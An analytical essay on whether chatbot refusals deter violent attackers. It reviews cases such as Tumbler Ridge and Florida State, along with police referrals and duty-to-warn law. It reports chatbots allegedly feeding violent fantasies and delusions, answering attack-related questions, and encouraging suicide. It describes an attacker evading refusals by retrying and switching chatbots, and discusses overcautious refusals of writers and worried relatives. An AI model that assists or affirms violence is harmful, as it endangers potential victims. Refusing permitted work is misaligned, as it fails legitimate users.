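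These figures come from OpenAI, which is a defendant and chose which messages to quote. The hundreds of refusals make the company look careful, and the attacker's use of a second chatbot also helps it by making ChatGPT look less important. SpaceXAI and the families' lawyers had not responded when Mekelburg wrote. Musk had publicly criticised OpenAI over the shooting in February, months before anyone connected Grok with it.

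According to The Guardian (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT engaged with her violent fantasies and then induced her to carry out the attack. They also claim that OpenAI's autumn updates made violent content easier for her to get, whereas OpenAI says the updates frustrated her so much that she left. Bond reports that the suits also allege that executives overruled staff who wanted to alert the police, which OpenAI denies.

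OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, the news site TechCrunch observed that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny what ChatGPT did. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can refuse someone 1,800 times and still give her a lot of harmful help.

The full logs would settle some of this. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI then asked a federal judge to keep them sealed, citing the police investigation and privacy law. She rejected the request on 3 December and ordered the communications made public (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

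According to Bot Mutiny, the order covers only complaints and legal briefs that draw on the conversations, and the two sides must still negotiate over the complete logs. The judge also allowed the parties to black out specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons. That is sensible, but it will prevent outsiders from judging how useful the most dangerous answers were.

### What her switching shows

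This is the clearest known example of an attacker doing what the second premise of the substitution argument predicts. She complained about refusals, said she would go elsewhere, and apparently did. She also tried to take the memories ChatGPT had stored about her, but the messages OpenAI quoted don't show whether she gave them to another model.

Switching chatbots still caused her some difficulty. When she ran out of messages on Grok, she had to wait, pay or try something else. She tried ChatGPT, which refused. One company's usage limit and another's refusal together left her without help from either chatbot, though perhaps for only a few hours.

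She also never fully stopped using ChatGPT. Vennavally-Rao reports that she was still using it on the day of the attack, when her last exchanges were about earlier shootings. Even after a 90% fall, someone who had been sending 200 messages a day would still be sending 20.

The fall in her questions to ChatGPT also doesn't measure how much she used Grok. She may have asked ChatGPT less because she already had what she wanted, or because her state of mind had changed. A third ChatGPT account is also plausible, since OpenAI didn't find her second until after the attack.

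The third premise, that the substitute is as useful, has not been tested in this case because no Grok logs are public. The user was frustrated when she predicted that Grok "would've done it", and she may have hoped to shame ChatGPT into answering. Grok could have given her the same help, given her worse instructions with more encouragement, or refused her too. Investigators may already know the answer, since the Royal Canadian Mounted Police told Mekelburg that it had obtained information from a number of social media and digital platforms.

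OpenAI dates her complaint to after the autumn updates, but she had been discussing gun violence with ChatGPT since at least June. Stricter replies in the autumn couldn't undo anything she had already learned, so her case can't show what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused from the first message.

### Why 1,800 refusals are a poor test of firm ones

OpenAI's count of 1,800 refusals doesn't show how often ChatGPT helped her, because it leaves out the total number of violent requests she made. A defender of the substitution argument could cite the fact that she attacked despite those refusals, but she may also have received many answers. If, for illustration, she made 2,000 violent requests, ChatGPT refused 90% of them and still answered 200. A chatbot that refused all 2,000 would have given her no help, with only 11% more refusals.

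Repeated attempts make the number of refusals even less informative. Someone who needs ten facts and gets each on the tenth attempt has been refused 90 times but still has all ten facts.

Inconsistent refusals may also encourage persistence. Psychologists have long known that behaviour takes longer to fade if it was rewarded only some of the time. A user who occasionally gets an answer after several refusals learns to keep trying. Some of the 1,800 refusals may therefore have been responses to requests that earlier answers encouraged.

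If ChatGPT had refused consistently, she might have stopped after 20 attempts. She might then have lost interest in planning, or she might have moved to Grok months earlier and done all of her planning there. Her later behaviour makes the second possibility quite believable, so ChatGPT's inconsistent refusals make the case weaker evidence for the substitution argument, but not evidence against it.

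### Whether the shooting needed a chatbot

She could probably have carried out a shooting without one. She had guns at home and lived in a small town with one obvious target. Mother Jones reports that she had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospital treatment, drug abuse and heavy involvement with violent and extremist material online. She had dropped out of school years earlier. Police had come to the home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they confiscated guns there and later returned them, though authorities said those were not the guns she used.

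There is little reason to think that *information* from ChatGPT decided whether she attacked, unless the help with weapon-making turns out to have mattered. It is less clear whether the conversations as a whole did. She spent months describing mass murder to ChatGPT, which answered every message, often cooperatively. This could have strengthened her resolve, or the fantasies could have been a symptom of a resolve she already had, and the public record is consistent with either explanation.

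### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. WCTV, a Tallahassee television station, obtained the suspect's ChatGPT conversations from a state attorney's office, and Mother Jones summarises its findings. He had written about suicidal thoughts and asked what happened to school shooters in court and when the campus was crowded. Three minutes before he began firing, he asked how to operate a gun he had with him. ChatGPT answered and offered to tailor its advice further.

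That summary includes no refusals, so the case doesn't show how he would have reacted to one. But with three minutes left, even a short delay could have left him without an answer. The answer could have affected the death toll only if he used that gun and would not have worked out the answer himself.

But a new gun owner might send the same message, so ChatGPT would have had reason to refuse it only in light of the earlier ones about suicide and school shooters. Law360 reports that OpenAI has told a court it could not have known what he planned. If that is true, a stricter rule about which requests to refuse would have made no difference. Otherwise, the failure was in not connecting his messages, and whether he could have found the same facts elsewhere is a separate question.

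### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

Two bombings fit the substitution argument better. On 1 January 2025, a suicidal man with a military background blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Nobody else died. Mother Jones reports that he had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on avoiding surveillance. OpenAI said the answers were already public and came with warnings, which did not stop him. With his background, he might have managed with a search engine, but that is a guess, because "feedback" could mean anything from confirming what he knew to correcting a serious mistake.

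In May 2025 a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. In a criminal complaint that June, federal prosecutors cited records from an unnamed AI chat program showing that he had researched explosives. They also accused a second man of shipping ingredients to the bomber and staying at the bomber's home for about two weeks to experiment with him. The second man died in custody soon afterwards, so the allegations never went to trial.

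If the prosecutors were right, the bomber had an accomplice, who could help him more than another chatbot could by supplying materials, seeing what went wrong and sharing the work. A refusal from the chat program would still have left him with his most useful source of help. It is not clear from the public account of the complaint whether the program refused any of his questions.

### Pirkkala

In May 2025 a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. He had used ChatGPT for nearly four months and made hundreds of queries about attack methods, hiding evidence and earlier mass killings, according to Mother Jones, which cites a CNN report on court documents.

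A knife attack requires almost no technical knowledge, so most of those queries can't have been necessary. He may have been rehearsing, looking for reassurance, or putting off a decision. So the number of questions someone asks is a poor measure of how much the answers contribute to an attack.

Four months is also a long time for a teenager to stay equally committed to a plan. If he wavered during that time, consistent refusals might have made the plan less absorbing. There is no public evidence that he did, though, and a boy willing to ask hundreds of questions might well have asked them elsewhere. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the case by April 2026, and Mother Jones does not report how many of his requests, if any, ChatGPT refused.

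### When a chatbot supplied agreement

In some other cases, the chatbot mainly agreed with the user. Mother Jones describes a Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in August 2025. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fed his paranoid beliefs, including the belief that she had tried to poison him. A Pittsburgh man pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening 11 women. Court documents show that he treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend" and used it to justify his thinking.

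In a third case, a wrongful death suit alleges that Google's Gemini exploited a Florida man's emotional attachment by sending him on delusional missions. On one, he was armed and close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. The suit also alleges that Gemini then encouraged his suicide. Google replied that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are not perfect.

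The substitution argument is about facts that an attacker could find elsewhere, such as in a manual, so it applies poorly to these cases. A manual can't tell a man that he is right about his mother. He might find people with similar delusions through a search engine, or another chatbot that agrees with him just as readily, but these substitutes are less obviously equivalent because part of the effect came from a long relationship with one particular chatbot. The allegations may not hold up in court. Even if they do, this kind of help would be harder for a chatbot to recognise and decline than a request for instructions.

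The man near Miami's airport did not carry out the attack, but nothing in the lawsuit, as Mother Jones describes it, suggests that a refusal stopped him.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

There appears to be no public case in which someone abandoned a planned attack because a chatbot refused to help. People who give up on their own leave almost no records, so we should expect to find no such case even if they were common.

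The closest available evidence is the confidential casework of threat assessors. One assessor described half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots to Mother Jones, most of which concerned possible violence at corporate workplaces. Because people noticed these users and intervened, the cases wouldn't show what a refusal can do on its own, even if every user was stopped.

Attackers who successfully switch to another model can also be missed. If ChatGPT refuses an attacker and he then plans everything on a model running on his own computer, investigators may find only a few old refusals, or nothing. Corporate accounts are another gap, because more than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans whose terms largely keep their conversations from OpenAI. An AI industry source called this a "total blind spot". The known cases therefore leave out the people who gave up, who would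 be the best evidence against the substitution argument, as well as some of the people who switched most completely, whose cases would support it best.

The way logs become public also skews the record. The Florida State conversations came from a prosecutor's office, the Finnish ones from a court file, and the Tumbler Ridge ones from unnamed sources and then a lawsuit. Each release covers what someone wanted to prove or had to hand over. ChatGPT appears most often partly because so many people use it. Threat assessors told Mother Jones that they had also seen urgent cases involving other chatbots, which they declined to name, and Grok was not mentioned in connection with Tumbler Ridge for ten months.

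Calculating a rate would also require the number of people who seriously planned an attack and were refused. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 800 million users and handles over 2.5 billion queries a day. If one query in a billion came from someone seriously planning an attack, there would be about 900 such queries a year. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's refusals alone would equal about two years of such queries, so a count of messages doesn't show how many people were involved.

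OpenAI could provide better evidence from data it already holds. It could report how many of the users it flagged for violent requests before the autumn 2025 updates stopped asking, how many kept trying and how many largely left. It has given that information about only one user, who is known only because she killed eight people. The full figures would not show where users went after leaving, but they would include people who never attacked anyone.

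Finally, an attacker's use of a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the attack. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so some attackers will have used it simply because it is an everyday tool. One leading practitioner cautioned Mother Jones that individual examples don't prove the technology alone can cause violence, since a shooter's motives usually have many influences. An attack that follows a refusal also doesn't show how many other people stopped after being refused.

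| Attack | Help sought | Refused or given | Where else they turned | What they already had | Likely outcome without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives, avoiding surveillance | Given, with warnings | Not reported | Military background | Probably similar |
| Florida State, April 2025 | Timing, operating a gun, legal consequences | Given | Not reported | A gun | Probably still an attack; effect on deaths unclear |
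| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Explosives | Not reported | An alleged accomplice | Ingredients and practical help, prosecutors said | Probably still a bombing |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Methods, concealing evidence, past killings | At least partly given; refusals not reported | Not reported | Access to the school and a simple weapon | Possible without help; effect on resolve unknown |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Tactics, weapons, violent fantasies | Both, inconsistently | A second ChatGPT account; Grok, by her own account | Guns at home | Possible without help; effect on resolve and weapons unknown |

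## What else a refusal does: delay, discouragement and lost warning signs

A refusal withholds information, but it also delays the user and denies him an approving companion while he plans. It may send him somewhere nobody can see him, which could make him more dangerous. The fifth premise of the substitution argument leaves out these other effects. It holds that a refusal only withholds information, which would make a user who finds the same facts elsewhere exactly as dangerous as if the chatbot had answered.

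### What a delay is worth

A delay helps only if, in the extra time, someone notices the plan or the planner loses interest. Suppose, for illustration, that each week of planning carries a 5% chance that one of these happens. A three-week delay would then prevent about 14% of attacks, a one-week delay 5%, and a one-day delay less than 1%. Finding another chatbot usually takes minutes, so at rates like these, delay alone prevents very little.

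Even this assumes that the delay postpones the attack by the same amount of time. Marcus has already chosen a date, so he might lose an evening to searching and still attack on that date.

Delay is worth much more when somebody is already looking for the attacker. In June 2026 Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported his ChatGPT messages to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, says the state police received the information three days before the arrest. The police believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son by the following day. If they were right, a one-day delay could have decided whether the boy lived. The man's lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

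### Encouragement and "facilitated fixation"

Andrea Ringrose, the Vancouver threat assessor, told Mother Jones that chatbots produce "facilitated fixation". Vulnerable people look for someone to confirm how they feel, and a chatbot can supply both the confirmation and a plan. The assessor with psychiatric expertise said this builds up as a chatbot collects details from what a person writes and mirrors his thoughts back to him, which keeps him talking. Getting technical answers also makes him feel he is getting away with something, which the assessor called "intoxicating and reinforcing".

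If the assessors are right, answering can do harm even when every fact in the answer is public. A user who is refused would have to find both equally good information and an equally agreeable companion. He may well succeed, since other chatbots are agreeable too.

A Texas teenager's conversations with ChatGPT show that information may be only a small part of what a chatbot provides. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mother Jones summarises, he spent hours at a time asking ChatGPT to write scenarios in which he attacked his school, and ChatGPT joined in. He also asked for tactical information, but most of what the Journal describes is shared fantasy, which he couldn't have got from a manual.

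OpenAI knows of no violence he has committed since. The fantasies may have been harmless, or he may have come close to an attack and stopped for other reasons. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a compliant chatbot makes people more willing to attack, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

OpenAI now acts as though refusing to give information can matter even when it is available elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes limits that the company announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will tell every user less about earlier massacres and their perpetrators, including facts that other websites already publish. It will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. OpenAI defended the answers ChatGPT gave in Las Vegas and Florida by saying that the facts were already public, but if that were all that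 mattered, there would be no point in withholding such facts now.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

### Replies that speak to a person's doubts

When a chatbot ends a conversation, it stops encouraging the person but also loses any chance of changing their mind. The threat assessor who read Mark Follman's test conversation told Mother Jones that almost nothing in ChatGPT's replies would have supported a user's mixed feelings. He would want someone to ask what was wrong, show that they cared and, at the right moment, urge the person to tell an adult about the thoughts. General safety reminders don't do this, particularly when they are surrounded by tactical advice. But he said there was no evidence that chatbots can yet respond adequately to someone in this state. He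 was describing what a skilled person would do, and the same words from a chatbot might not have the same effect.

The nearest experimental evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue against it using evidence, while others chatted about an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group, and the drop was still there two months later.

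So a chatbot can change minds even on subjects where people are known to be stubborn. However, a conspiracy theory makes factual claims that evidence can weaken, whereas a grievance against a former employer may be accurate. The volunteers had also agreed to have the conversation, while someone planning an attack can close the app at the first objection. The experiment measured changes in belief, not in violent behavior. The result might apply best to someone whose plans rest on a false belief, like the Connecticut man who thought his mother was poisoning him, but delusions may resist evidence more than ordinary conspiracy theories do.

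Nobody appears to have tested whether a supportive refusal leads to less violence than a bare one. Existing comparisons mostly measure which refusals people prefer. In one discouraging case, ChatGPT suggested professional help to the Tumbler Ridge attacker more than 500 times, according to OpenAI's court filing. The suggestion probably meant nothing to her by then, though it might have meant more from a chatbot that had never joined in. Adding a crisis line to a refusal takes one sentence, so it is worth doing even if it very rarely works.

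### Resentment and lost warning signs

A refusal could also make someone angrier. A lonely person who has confided in a chatbot for months may feel that it has rejected him too, and ordinary users complain more after refusals. But no public account of a chatbot-related attack gives a refusal as the motive, and irritation with an app is minor compared with the grievances attackers usually describe. Resentment probably matters mainly because it makes people stop using the chatbot.

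When refused users leave a chatbot, the company that runs it may lose warning signs. A classmate can see a threatening post on social media and report it, but Mother Jones points out that usually only the AI company can see a chatbot conversation. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks these conversations reveal more than web searches do. He says in The Star that almost anyone could type a few words about bombs into Google, while a conversation has much more content to judge. A user who switches to a search engine is therefore harder to recognise as a threat, and no company can see what a user asks an open-weight model running on his own computer.

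If a refusal drives a user away, the company still has a record of the refused request, which may itself be a warning sign, but it never sees what the user would have written next. The Brazilian farmer sent messages to ChatGPT for almost two months. If a refusal had driven him away in the first week, OpenAI might never have had enough to report.

An invented example shows how much good refusals would have to do to make up for this. Suppose 100 would-be attackers use a chatbot that answers them, and the company's reports to the police stop ten. If refusals drive 40 of the 100 to unmonitored services, and reports still stop a tenth of those who stay, reports will stop only six. Refusals must then prevent at least four attacks in other ways to break even. These figures are not known for any real chatbot.

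This is still a poor argument for answering. A company that helps an attacker so that he keeps talking improves his plan while hoping its software will notice him. Police sometimes let a suspect carry on to gather evidence, but they have officers watching him. A company can also refuse dangerous requests but leave the account open, which preserves some of the warning signs for as long as the user stays.

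### The case against a ban without a referral

When a company bans a user, he learns that it has noticed him, and it loses its view of that account. If the company tells nobody else, he can still continue elsewhere, and the only organisation that knew about the danger can no longer follow it. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations often talk themselves out of reporting by dwelling on what would happen if they were wrong. They are then left with a record of their concern about someone who may go on to kill people.

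OpenAI answers that it has to protect the privacy of hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT responsibly. It has also said that an unnecessary police visit can distress a user and their family. Michael German, the former FBI agent, agrees that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and adds that police have often responded badly to accurate reports. Police already knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker and had once taken guns from her home, so one more report might not have changed anything.

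Marple suggested a less creditable motive in The Star, that companies may stay silent to protect their reputations. Reporting a user means handing over the conversation, including anything the chatbot said that made matters worse. Privacy and reputation are both reasons not to report, so outsiders can't easily tell which one decided a case.

A company can also warn parents. According to Constantin, OpenAI has alerted them since July 2026 when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, but only if the family has linked its accounts. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house and can act the same evening. But a parent may also be a target, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker's first victims were her mother and brother.

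### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how software flags signs of danger, which trained staff read alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. Staff can dismiss the case, refer it for a fuller investigation or ban the user. If that investigation finds an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

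In June 2025, OpenAI checked the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account for "credible and imminent planning", a test likely to miss people who plan slowly. Her attack was eight months away, so even someone who foresaw it might not have called it imminent.

In her February 2026 letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary said OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible. The risk of violence still has to be imminent, but staff can now identify such a risk even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary said OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today.

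OpenAI's leaders also chose not to report the Texas teenager. That decision may have been correct, or merely lucky.

The prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December 2026 complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who indicate a plan to harm others, according to ABC News. OpenAI says it notifies police of imminent and credible risks. But it decides for itself which risks qualify, so the complaint is fair.

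### What the reports have achieved

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI reported users to law enforcement more than 200 times, and it says these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has more than 800 million users, so this is roughly one referral for every four million users.

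To support its claim, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases, including the Brazilian farmer's. Police who searched his home found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, and a police official told the BBC that everything OpenAI had reported was confirmed. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. By September prosecutors had not charged him, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI had given investigators his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies would show whether ChatGPT had refused him, encouraged him or urged him to get help.

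The other was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It seems to be the one described in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Police arrested him after OpenAI's report, and a court later gave him eight years' probation. His lawyer said he owned no firearms.

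Police had good reason to act in both cases, but nobody can know whether either man would have killed anyone. Both had also threatened someone they knew, so officers had a particular person to protect. Vague talk of a massacre gives police much less information to act on.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of conversations it ends automatically or a breakdown of referrals by country. Without knowing what happened after each referral, readers won't be able to judge how many attacks the system prevented.

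### Why most flagged users would be harmless

Future attackers are so rare that even very accurate monitoring would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are preparing an attack. Monitoring software flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then report 80% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the flagged harmless users. They would report 72 attackers and about 1,000 harmless users.

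| Invented example | Preparing an attack | Harmless | Share preparing an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Users the software flags | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Users the company reports | 72 | about 1,000 | 7% |

In this example, about 14 of every 15 people the company reports are harmless. Its software and reviewers rarely make mistakes, but harmless users outnumber attackers by a million to one, so even those rare mistakes produce far more false alarms than there are attackers.

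Now suppose the company loosens its criteria. Reviewers report 80 of the attackers rather than 72, but they also report 5% of the flagged harmless users, or about 5,000 people. For each additional attacker, they report about 500 more harmless users. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what the police do next, because a short conversation at the door is very different from 54 days in custody. German also warned in The Star that police can do little with reports that aren't timely, relevant and actionable.

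Better evidence about each user makes reports much more accurate. If reviewers reported only 0.1% of the flagged harmless users and still caught 72 attackers, about 42% of those reported would be dangerous. A long conversation about killing a named person by a certain date might allow this sort of accuracy, but a single question about guns could not. OpenAI's 200 referrals suggest that it is very selective, which should limit false alarms but probably means it also misses more dangerous people.

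### Whether companies have a duty to warn

The Star explains that American privacy laws from the early days of email generally stop technology companies from disclosing users' conversations without a judge's permission. The laws allow companies to warn the police in emergencies that threaten death or serious physical injury, but generally don't require it. Federal law requires companies to report child-exploitation material but appears to have no equivalent requirement for threats of violence.

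In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge him, whereas an AI company may know only what a user types. OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone about the Tumbler Ridge or Florida State attackers. The courts have apparently not yet decided the lawsuits, which could still create such a duty or reject it.

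Marple wants a law that would require chatbot companies to file reports of suspicious activity, as banks do when a transaction may be linked to a crime. He thinks the police, rather than company employees, should judge whether a threat is credible. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, thinks such a law could backfire. The US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government, and generally not to private companies looking through their own systems. If a law made companies search on the government's behalf, courts might treat them as government agents and their investigations as unconstitutional searches.

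Canada had no specific law on the subject when the attack happened. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief Owen and Hayes wrote after the shooting, calls Canada the only G7 country without a digital safety regulator or online harms legislation. Canadian authorities promised to make technology companies report threats, and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

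Owen and Hayes argue against starting with compulsory reports, which could conflict with privacy and with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They would rather require companies to assess the risks of their chatbots and publish plans for reducing them, and have an independent regulator enforce the rules. A design rule could stop a chatbot from joining in a teenager's fantasies about attacking his school, whereas a report to the police would come only after hours of such conversation.

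### What legitimate users lose

Novelists, researchers and hunters all have innocent reasons to ask about weapons or attacks. OpenAI's new limits on answers about past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", according to Constantin's quotation from the company, so a historian can't get a fuller answer by explaining her work. This rule has a sensible basis, because anyone can claim to be a historian and a chatbot can't check. The prosecutors want a similar rule for users who mention guns and show violent or suicidal intent. ABC News reports that once a chatbot had switched to a crisis protocol, the user could not undo it by calling the conversation role play, so a novelist who forgot to mention her novel at the start would not be able to reverse the switch by explaining later.

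Teenagers lose more, because ChatGPT will stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems even if they show no sign of violent intent. A 16-year-old who hunts with her family may lose little by having to ask them instead. Adults whom OpenAI's software mistakes for teenagers can confirm their age through a verification company, but they give up some privacy by doing so. OpenAI has not promised to publish how often the software makes this mistake.

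Little recent evidence shows how much refusals hurt legitimate users overall, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* suggests that many refusals of story writers are arbitrary, since repeating the request often worked. The request was no safer the second time, so either the refusal or the answer was probably a mistake. Partial answers should reduce the harm to these users, since a novelist can often manage without the details that would make a scene usable as instructions.

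Marple says that the people who set off false alarms include fiction writers and researchers who invent convincing threats to see how chatbots respond. Refusing them by mistake usually wastes a few minutes of their time, but reporting them can bring the police to their homes. A company should therefore need much stronger evidence to report someone than to refuse them.

Refusing a frightened relative could do much more harm. In most of the school shootings the Secret Service reviewed, at least one other person knew beforehand. Suppose a girl finds a list of weapons and a date in her brother's notebook, types it into a chatbot and asks whether she should worry. OpenAI says people will still be able to ask about warning signs, but her message contains the same words as an attacker's, and a cautious model might refuse it. She needs the chatbot to tell her to take the list seriously and whom to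 call, which it can do without discussing the weapons.
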